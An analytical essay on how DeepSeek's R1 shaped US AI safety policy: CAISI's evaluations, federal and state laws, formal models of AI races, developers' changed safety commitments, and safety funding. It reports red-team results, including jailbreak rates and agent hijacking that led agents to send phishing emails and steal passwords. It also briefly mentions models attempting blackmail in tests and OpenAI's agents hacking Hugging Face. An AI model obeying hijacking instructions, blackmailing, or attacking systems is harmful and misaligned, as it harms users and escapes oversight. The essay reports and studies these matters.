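The American institute changed more. Its director left in early February, and the government sent none of its staff to Paris. On 3 June Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used national security as cover for "censorship and regulations". He gave the centre these duties, among others:

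- make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons
- assess American and "adversary" AI systems, the use of foreign AI, and the state of international competition
- look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems
- guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

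Many people had expected Trump to close the institute, and some advocates of safeguards were relieved that it would keep testing for weapons risks. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie treated the change as a new name for the same core mission. That is fair as far as testing goes, but a body set up to study the dangers of AI now also had to measure the competition and oppose other countries' rules.

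Trump would almost certainly have changed the institute even if R1 had not been released, because Biden's officials had created it alongside the order that he revoked. R1 is more likely to have influenced the institute's duties concerning foreign AI. The evidence for this is mainly the timing, since Lutnick named neither China nor DeepSeek.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Trump's officials wrote that companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" and told agencies to find and remove rules that hindered AI. They asked NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. They also told agencies to consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether to give it certain federal funding.

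The same officials admitted that the inner workings of the most advanced models are "poorly understood", which makes them hard to predict. They recommended that DARPA, the defence research agency founded after Sputnik, run a programme on the interpretability and control of AI systems and their resistance to attack. CAISI was to help with the programme, publish evaluation guidance for other agencies, and bring officials and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. Later parts of the plan cover testing advanced models for national security risks and checking orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a dangerous virus.

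Race framing did not shut out safety research. Officials argued that the armed forces could make more use of AI if they understood it, which presented interpretability as a way to win the race. That argument supports research that makes AI more dependable, but not delaying a model or requiring a company to test it. The plan also included no budget for the research, so on its own it added little to safety resources.

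Trump had ordered the plan before the alarm over R1, and his party had promised deregulation in 2024. R1's influence is clearest in two passages. In one, the officials told CAISI to study whether advanced Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. In the other, they called for leading American open models "founded on American values", because open models might become the world's standard. In July 2024, Biden's Commerce Department had already advised against restricting open weights, but the best-known open models were then Meta's. R1 made it much easier to imagine the world building on Chinese ones.

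### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI tested R1, an updated R1 from May called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 public and private benchmarks. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself, so the results apply to the models and not to DeepSeek's app.

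| What CAISI measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Ability | The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best |
| Cost | GPT-5 mini cost 35% less than V3.1 for similar performance, averaged over 13 benchmarks |
| Jailbreaking: a known trick meant to get past a model's safeguards | R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, the American models to 8% |
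| Agent hijacking: hidden instructions in material that an AI agent reads | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to obey as those using leading American models |
| Propaganda | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives |

In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. NIST's summary does not name GPT-5 mini in the cost comparison, but Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) does.

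Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, a developer who makes models without the usual restrictions, thought CAISI's report was propaganda. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025), he points out that CAISI found no backdoors or spying, and that a model running on someone's own computer sends nothing to China. He also objects to the private benchmarks, which outsiders can't repeat.

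Hartford is right that the report shows no spying. His complaint about private benchmarks is weaker, because keeping questions secret stops developers from training on them. He also says CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, but it tested gpt-oss, which is open. CAISI did leave out Meta's Llama and France's Mistral. With so few open models in the test, it is hard to know how much of the gap in safeguards is specific to DeepSeek and how much is common to open models made on smaller budgets.

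The 94% figure is also less alarming than it looks, because anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Assessment* of GLM-5.2, a later Chinese model, makes a similar point. The hijacking result matters more to ordinary users, because a company might build an agent on DeepSeek and never learn that a malicious email could take it over.

A buyer can use a comparison like this to choose the safer model, but not to judge whether either is safe. In January 2025, shortly before R1, NIST published the institute's hijacking tests on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the best models at resisting such attacks. By designing attacks for that model, the testers raised the attacks' success rate from 11% to 81%. Those tests exposed a weakness in one of the best American models, whereas the DeepSeek report made American models look good by showing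 that they were hijacked one-twelfth as often as DeepSeek's.

CAISI continued to examine American models. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the centre had found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, which the company then fixed. But the public heard about this work mainly when a company chose to describe it, while CAISI published detailed findings on Chinese models. CAISI later evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and NIST included a "CCP alignment score" in the results.

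The choice of which models to write about was political, but the later reports suggest that the staff measured them honestly. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put DeepSeek's new model about eight months behind the American frontier, although the tests DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of about two. It also found the model cheaper than the most comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks, which did not support claims that American AI dominates.

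R1's strongest effect on government safety work was to prompt tests of Chinese models. NIST says that R1 drove the spread of these models, with downloads of DeepSeek's up nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Without that spread, the government would have had little reason to test them. The tests were real safety work on widely used models, but their main practical use was to advise people against a competitor's product, and they imposed no new duty on any developer.

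### State laws

Soon after R1's release, the centre-left think tank Third Way warned in *7 Implications from the DeepSeek AI Release* that bipartisan support for safety guardrails might suffer, partly because of the rivalry with China and partly because people who wanted faster AI had gained influence among Republicans. The forecast held up in Washington but not in the states.

On 8 April 2025 a House subcommittee held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute used R1 to argue for a national framework that would override or pause state rules, though he had been recommending a pause since May 2024, before R1 was released. Thierer (2025) counted almost 1,000 AI proposals pending in states and cities. In testimony to another House subcommittee, he described American companies as squeezed between European regulation and a "Sacramento Effect" of state rules.

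On 22 May the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the race to China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the effort to remove it after a compromise with Ted Cruz collapsed. Opponents wanted to keep state laws that protected children and artists, and many Republican governors objected to losing power to Washington. The vote exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters of a ban joined the majority once they had lost. Still, the race argument failed against a coalition that could point to concrete harms.

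The administration kept trying to curb state AI laws. After it threatened in the Action Plan to withhold money from states, Republican leaders tried and failed to put a ban on such laws into the defence act that December. On 11 December Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department team to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. Nearly a year after R1's release, he again described a race with adversaries. The order could not cancel any state law by itself.

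Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in September 2024 and then asked a group of experts for advice. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind that bill, introduced SB 53 in early January 2025 and added its main safety requirements in July, after the experts had reported. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns about serious dangers.

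New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, was describing a draft before R1 came out. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, days after Trump's order, with changes that brought it closer to California's law. The New York law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

DeepSeek may have influenced one detail of the New York bill. The version that passed in June also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million, close to what DeepSeek had reported for V3. Otherwise, both states used the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations, far more than it took to train R1, so neither law would have applied to R1 on computing power alone. Opponents could fairly say that the rules applied almost entirely to American companies.

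SB 53 is also milder than SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a means of shutting a model down. Fear of losing to China may have contributed to the milder terms, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047 four months before R1 was released.

### Does deregulation make a country safer?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the thinking behind the federal changes the "Regulation Sacrifice". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* he defines it as the belief that extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He doesn't ask whether the race is real. He accepts national security as the goal and argues that giving up regulation for it makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

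- **Speed brings a lasting lead.** Abiri replies that AI abilities spread too fast, and cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
- **Rules slow developers down a lot.** He argues that clear rules can speed up investment by reducing uncertainty, and cites research that found environmental rules had little effect on competitiveness.
- **Being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.** He expects deregulation to leave it more exposed, at first to cyberattacks and automated propaganda, later to small groups with biological weapons, and eventually to AGI that nobody can control.

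Abiri finds a weaker form of the same bargain in China. In 2023, Chinese regulators dropped a licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI but kept security assessments and strict content rules. If each country removes safeguards because it fears the other, both become less safe.

R1 supports Abiri's first point well, since DeepSeek caught up to within months of the American frontier. His second point is less secure because, as he acknowledges, much of the research on regulation and innovation is about the environment, and evidence from car factories is a poor guide to AI companies. The speed at which AI spreads is also a problem for his third point. If a dangerous ability reaches freely downloadable Chinese models within months, American rules for American developers won't keep it from terrorists for long. Some of the safeguards he wants, such as checks on DNA orders, would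 work whichever model a terrorist used.

The best argument for light rules is Thierer's, in R Street Institute's *Ramifications of China’s DeepSeek Moment, Part 3*, that the United States cannot stop China's progress and can only advance faster. He has little faith in safety treaties, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly built a huge weapons programme. On this view, a rule that only one side obeys gives the other side an advantage. Thierer also argues that the country whose models the world uses will spread its values through them, and he points to the censorship built into R1. He does support some safety work, and wants agencies to have the resources to deal with AI's cybersecurity problems.

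This reply is strong against a treaty that nobody can check, and fairly strong against rules that delay new models. The American lead has averaged about seven months, so a rule that delayed every release by a month could shorten that lead by about a seventh. The reply is much weaker against laws like SB 53, which mostly require large companies to publish what they do and report what goes wrong. Thierer counts the state proposals but does not estimate how long any of them would delay a developer. DeepSeek caught up when no American state had a frontier safety law in force, so R1 is poor evidence that such laws would make the United States lose its lead.

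## How a smaller lead affects developers' caution

Yoshua Bengio warned in January 2025 that a developer with a rival close behind feels it has to speed up. In the best-known mathematical model of an AI race, a smaller lead makes the leader less careful. What the companies did after R1 only partly fits this pattern. OpenAI brought releases forward, and both OpenAI and Anthropic later made some of their safety promises depend on what rivals do. But OpenAI also delayed one release and paused some training for safety reasons, and much of the pressure seems to have come from other American companies.

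### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

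A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity", or how much it minds a rival's success. A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an e of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader chooses safety level s₁. The rival then has two options:

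- It can overtake. To make up the whole lead by skipping precautions, it must set its own safety just below s₁ − Δ, so its expected payoff is about s₁ − Δ.
- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s₁, and the rival values that success at 1 − e, so its expected payoff is (1 − e)s₁.

Overtaking pays only if s₁ − Δ > (1 − e)s₁, which simplifies to s₁ > Δ/e. The leader can therefore set its safety at Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1, without giving the rival a reason to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With e = 0.8 it works out as follows:

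| Lead Δ | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Rival's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0% | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 87.5% | 0.025 |

If the lead fell from 0.4 to 0.1 and the leader kept its safety at 0.5, the rival could overtake with a safety level just under 0.4. Overtaking would be worth about 0.4 to the rival, compared with 0.1 for letting the leader win. To prevent this, the leader cuts its safety to 0.125. Disaster then becomes so likely that the rival ends up worse off for having narrowed the gap, as the last column shows.

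Enmity affects caution as much as the lead does. With a lead of 0.4, raising enmity (e) from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces the leader's safety from 0.8 to 0.5. If describing AI development as a race persuades developers that a rival's success would be a catastrophe, it could therefore reduce their caution even when the lead stays the same.

The number of teams and what they know about each other also affect the danger. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and e is again 0.8, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

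| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 38% | 75% |
| Only its own capability | 63% | 80% |
| Everyone's capability | 59% | 79% |

The race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that can't tell whether cutting corners would win has less reason to cut them. Knowing everyone's capability can be more or less dangerous than knowing only one's own, depending on how hostile the teams are to each other and how much skill counts compared with risk-taking.

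### R1 as news about the lead

R1 revealed that the American lead was smaller than many people had thought, but it did not suddenly shrink that lead. In the model, R1 is therefore new information about Δ. AI companies probably learned less from R1 than politicians did, because they had been able to study V3 since December.

The Δ in the formula is the gap between the first and second teams. If OpenAI's closest rival was Google or Anthropic, learning that a Chinese company was also fairly close should not have changed OpenAI's best choice.

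If the model is extended to rivals that differ in enmity, the rival with the lowest Δ/e limits the leader's safety. In an invented example, an American rival that is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.5 limits the leader's safety to 0.2, while a more hostile Chinese rival that is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.9 would limit it to 0.33. The Chinese rival would affect the leader's safety only if it closed the gap to less than 0.18. The example shows why a Chinese advance can alarm a government and still have little effect on how a company behaves.

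### Limits of the model

Armstrong and colleagues list several simplifications. Real teams have uncertain information about each other, dislike some rivals more than others, and adjust step by step instead of going straight to the final outcome. Beyond these, the model assumes a single race with one prize, in which safety always slows a team down and only the winner can cause a disaster. Selling chatbots is not much like this, since a company that releases a new model second usually keeps most of its customers. Nobody can measure s or e for a real company, so the model can suggest the direction of an effect but not its size.

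It also leaves out luck, because the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added a parameter m for "decisiveness", meaning how reliably a small advantage wins the race. If k₁ and k₂ are two states' scores, the first state wins with this probability:

P = exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 55% of the time when m = 2 and 99% of the time when m = 50. As m grows without limit, the result approaches the one in *Racing to the Precipice*. When m is low, skipping precautions barely raises a state's chance of winning, so states mostly don't skip them.

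States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close may cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open information is more dangerous than secrecy only when races are highly decisive. In their worked example, this happens once decisiveness (m) reaches about 6, where a state with a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time.

They illustrate this with historical cases:

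| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities secret** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Long-range missiles in the 1950s: high risk |
| **Capabilities public** | The space race after Sputnik: high risk | The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons: low risk |

These cases were picked to illustrate the theory, so they don't test it. R1, like Sputnik, was a public demonstration by a close rival.

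Whether R1 was dangerous news therefore depends on how lasting an advantage the winner of the AI race would gain. If the first company to reach a certain level can use its AI to build better AI and extend its lead, being ahead by weeks could decide the race. So far, the experience with reasoning models suggests that early leads don't last. OpenAI was first with o1, and DeepSeek published a similar model four months later.

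*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence about how people behave when they fall behind. In the experiment, 338 people raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose either "Safe", which moved them forward one step, or "Unsafe", which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

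The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. In an unplanned analysis, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high when the rival had just done so. Players who were further ahead tended to be more careful, but only if both players had just chosen Safe. This last result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

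These findings were unplanned and need to be replicated, and the players risked only their own winnings. If the pattern is real, seeing a rival act carelessly affects people more than the size of the gap does. R1's weak safeguards might then have reduced other developers' caution more than its test scores did.

### When a close rival could make developers more careful

In some models, a close rival can make a developer more cautious. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe two firms that earn more as their technology improves. Each advance at the frontier also adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both businesses. A firm that stops keeps the profits from what it has already built. At first the extra profit outweighs the risk, so each firm continues whatever the other does. Later, each would prefer to stop if the other stopped too.

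If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the leader still goes at least as far as a firm without competition would. But neither goes past the point where a firm would choose to stop if its rival's technology stayed frozen at the same level, because each knows that its rival will notice and then have its own reasons to stop. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, or if each thinks it too likely that the other is a reckless firm that will never stop, both may keep racing until disaster occurs.

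Fudenberg and Koh begin with a real example of these preferences. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In this model, the gap between the first and second firms does not directly affect the risk. R1 matters because it added another company whose decision to stop would count, and because American companies would find it harder to observe and trust DeepSeek than each other.

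A rival that catches up quickly also makes being first less valuable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, a government chooses between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the "winner's advantage" can range from none to total. The smaller the advantage, the less reason a government has to accept the risk. R1 was slight evidence that such advantages don't last, although hardly any politicians drew that conclusion.

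Hostility can reverse the effect of the gap. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competing states, a moderately hostile state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up. Between highly hostile states, however, the shared risk can fall as the gap closes, probably because a hostile state that is far behind has little to lose by taking the risk.

Whether rivals can strike a bargain may also depend on the size of the gap. *The IAEA Solution* examines a pact in which the trailing state gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for being first is large, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A gap of some months might fall within that range, but nobody knows the range's limits in practice.

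### What OpenAI did after R1

On 27 January 2025 Sam Altman called R1 "impressive" and promised much better models. In the same post he wrote "we will pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. This is the most direct evidence that R1 made a developer move faster. But Altman did not say which releases would come early, and he also wrote that OpenAI would mostly continue with its research plans, according to Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*.

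OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, on 31 January, about when it had already planned to. On 2 February it launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, but it didn't publish the safety report until 25 February, more than three weeks after the first customers could use the tool. R1 may have contributed to that hurry, though OpenAI never said so.

In April the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some safety testers only days to examine new models, when it had given GPT-4's testers months. According to The Decoder, the cuts have taken place since GPT-4's release in March 2023, so R1 cannot have started them and at most added to existing pressure.

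There was also a technical reason for faster testing. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it had built automated tests to keep up. Automated tests can cover a lot in a few days, but they are less likely than human testers to find a danger that nobody thought to test for, and people may need weeks to find one.

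OpenAI published that update on 15 April, with a new clause about rivals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets safeguards for models whose dangerous abilities are "High" or "Critical". Under the clause, if another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of danger. It must first confirm that this has really happened, and then meet three conditions:

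- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- OpenAI publicly admits the change
- its safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's, and it shares information to prove this.

Fortune (2025) reports criticism of this clause. Its conditions are stricter than the critics' summary suggests, but it still ties OpenAI's safeguards to those of the least careful developer, because it only requires them to be better than that rival's. An open-weight model is especially likely to trigger the clause, because anyone can remove the model's safeguards. If a future Chinese open model had High abilities in biology, OpenAI could argue that its own restrictions no longer prevented much harm.

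The idea behind OpenAI's clause predates R1. Anthropic's policy of October 2024, three months earlier, already allowed for lower safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI's clause does not name DeepSeek or China, and would apply equally to an American company. In May 2026 OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

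R1 had a clearer effect on OpenAI's attitude to open models. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025), Altman says the company needs a new open-source strategy. But in July he postponed the planned open model to run more safety tests, and OpenAI released it in August as gpt-oss. The delay suggests that a close rival does not always make developers less careful, because this was the model OpenAI had the most reason to hurry.

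OpenAI went further in August 2026. After its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. It had also judged that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the level at which its framework required a pause. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. Two weeks is about 7% of a seven-month lead over China, but it may be a large part of a lead over Anthropic or Google. The pause is therefore modest evidence that a company will give up some of its lead after a serious failure of its own.

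### Anthropic's changing commitments

Anthropic's conduct in the first months after R1 doesn't fit the prediction that a smaller lead makes developers less cautious. In May 2025 it introduced stronger protections for its new Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The safeguards cost money and sometimes blocked harmless questions.

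The larger change came 13 months after R1, when Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company's first safety policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that commitment. Semafor quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

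Anthropic argues in its current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the overall risk depends on every developer. In its view, if one developer paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It has also promised to keep to the industry-wide standards when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

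This is close to what Fudenberg and Koh would expect, since each firm will stop only if it can see the others stop. It is also the clearest case of a company changing a safety commitment because of competition. However, Anthropic gave up a firm promise because of a problem it only expected to have, and it admits that the situation it fears, in which careless companies overtake a careful one that pauses, "has not yet arisen". Instead, it committed to publishing reports on the risks of its models and aims to have outside experts review them. The reports and reviews could help rivals trust each other, but they cannot stop a release.

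### Spending after R1

Investors sold Nvidia's shares on 27 January because they feared that companies would need fewer chips. The companies' own plans soon suggested otherwise:

| Company | Date of announcement in 2025 | Planned capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 3 January | $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June |
| OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle (Stargate) | 21 January | Up to $500 billion over four years |
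| Meta | 24 January | $60–65 billion in 2025 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 4 February | About $75 billion in 2025 |
| Amazon | 6 February | About $100 billion in 2025 |

Three of the five announcements came before the market fall, so R1 did not start the spending boom. Alphabet and Amazon announced large increases over their 2024 spending soon after the fall. R1 clearly did not make them spend less, but they were already expanding fast, and there is little evidence that it made them spend more.

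Private investors also recovered quickly. On 28 January, Aaron Jacobson of the investment firm NEA told Fortune (2025) that DeepSeek was "a gut check relative to valuations". About two months later, OpenAI raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, the largest funding round ever for a private technology company, according to *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman, 2025).

In the model, buying chips raises a company's capability but leaves it free to choose how cautious to be. However, a company that has raised such large sums has to earn them back, which makes delays more expensive. Caution and expansion can still go together. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote about "pacing" its models and announced in the same newsletter that it had joined a data-centre project in Ohio of about 8 gigawatts.

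### Chinese pressure and American pressure

The timing suggests that American rivals affected developers' caution more than Chinese ones did. OpenAI had been shortening its safety tests since 2023, when no Chinese company was close behind. Anthropic wrote its first clause about careless competitors before R1, and its 2026 policy refers to frontier developers in general. American companies also compete for the same customers, investors and researchers, and a better model from one can take business from another within weeks.

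DeepSeek put pressure on other developers mainly through price and openness. R1 was free to download and much cheaper to use than o1, which gave OpenAI a reason to publish an open model. DeepSeek was only one influence on that decision, according to the full headline of Goldman's article.

China may matter more as a reason companies give in public. "We must stay ahead of China" is a better argument for going faster than "we must stay ahead of Google", and companies can use it without showing that their closest rival is Chinese. But an agreement among American companies to slow down would be hard to keep if Chinese companies were a few months behind and had not joined. So DeepSeek may have little effect on how careful American companies are now but a large effect on what they could agree to.

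### For and against racing

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that the United States should try to avoid a race to superintelligence. They see three dangers. The first is that America might lose. The second is that the race might lead to war, because a country that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage could attack first, and because the world depends on Taiwan, whose status is disputed, for advanced chips. The third is that the winner might lose control of the superintelligence, because a race leaves less time for safety research and rewards whoever is least careful.

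The third danger is the strongest part of their case, since it applies even to the winner. The risk of war is harder to judge. They concede that a country's leaders would hesitate to bomb a nuclear power's data centres over a technology they may regard as science fiction.

The best argument for keeping a lead also rests on the concern about losing control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in June 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and spend extra time on safety. The race model partly supports him, because a larger lead (Δ) allows more safety (s). A careful developer that drops out also leaves the race to a less careful one, which is Anthropic's reason for staying in it.

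Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner assumes both that China would let itself fall decisively behind without attacking and that Washington would want to use its lead for safety. They see little sign of that intention under Trump. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator in the United States.

Racing to build such a lead can also defeat its purpose. A developer that gets ahead by skipping precautions has already given up the safety the lead was meant to provide. If its rival speeds up in response, Δ stays the same and both have less time. A lead helps safety only if the leader can gain it without cutting corners, keep it when rivals respond, and then use the extra time to be more careful. The last condition has the least evidence behind it. OpenAI's two-week pause is the nearest example, but it followed a failure by the company's own agents,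 and there is no sign that OpenAI felt comfortably ahead.

The philosophers' proposal requires less trust between countries than a treaty would. They want countries to share what they learn about controlling AI, as the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so the leading country would have a reason to share such methods, and it could do so without slowing down. Sharing them would help a hurried rival only if they were quick to apply, because a developer skipping precautions to save time will skip the slow ones first.

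## Whether money, people and research for safety grew

Funding and staff for AI safety have both grown since R1's release. The largest funder of AI safety doubled its grants in 2025 and expects almost to triple them in 2026, and the British government has promised its AI safety institute more money. But hardly any of the funders gave R1 as a reason, and the biggest increases came more than a year after its release. R1 had a clearer effect on what researchers studied, because anyone could read its chain of thought and download its weights. It also drew a lot of attention to weak safeguards, but that attention led to little funding.

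### Philanthropic grants

Most charitable money for AI safety comes through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives its totals since 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype. Its figures since 2023 are in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the small grant-making platform Manifund keeps up to date.

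| Funder | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | No comparable figure | $168m | $351m | Over $1bn expected | Its own count of commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $33m | $41m | $35m | $64m | All its gifts and grants, most of them for AI safety |

Coefficient's public grants database shows about $46 million for AI safety in 2023, but it uses a narrower definition than the $168 million figure, so comparing the two would exaggerate the growth. Funding still grew steeply later. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave less in 2025, the year of R1, than in 2024. Nearly half the money in its main 2026 round comes from Moskovitz, who had not funded earlier rounds.

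Manifund's estimates of giving by 13 funders add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The actual rise is probably smaller, because some money is counted twice when funders give to each other, several of the 2026 figures are targets, and five funders have nothing listed for 2025. Giving by the other eight grew about 2.5 times.

Totals for earlier years are even less reliable. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for 2024, so Manifund's 2025 total would show little or no growth, but the two estimates almost certainly count different things. I trust the figures from single funders more than any total for the field.

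### Did R1 prompt the grants?

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving argued that AI safety needed more donors. Its staff pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached the company's "High" risk level for biological and chemical misuse, and that other models had tried to blackmail their designers in artificial tests. They admitted they had been slow to see that more capable models made technical safety work more valuable, and said they were now catching up. Coefficient Giving attributed the much larger increase of 2026 to rapid progress in AI, coding agents, the fast-growing revenue of AI companies and an expected wave of new donors. It did not cite R1 or China as a reason in either document.

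On 6 February 2025, ten days after the market fall, Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, offered $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, including how to make models do more of their reasoning in readable text. A call that detailed takes longer than ten days to prepare, so R1 can't have prompted it. OpenAI's o1, released the previous September, is more likely to have influenced the inclusion of readable reasoning.

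Changes in grantmaking, together with the models of 2025 and 2026, explain the growth well enough without R1. The person who runs this grantmaking took over around March 2025 and has since sped up decisions and encouraged grantees to ask for more. R1 could still have contributed to the 2026 figures, since grants take time and funders don't list everything that influences them. It was part of the "rapid progress" that Coefficient describes, and today's coding agents are reasoning models.

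If R1 had worked as a focusing event for safety, it should have brought in new donors. In July 2026 the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reported that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new converts. Some new donors have appeared since. In September the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to AI safety over three to seven years, though he had been funding it since 2023.

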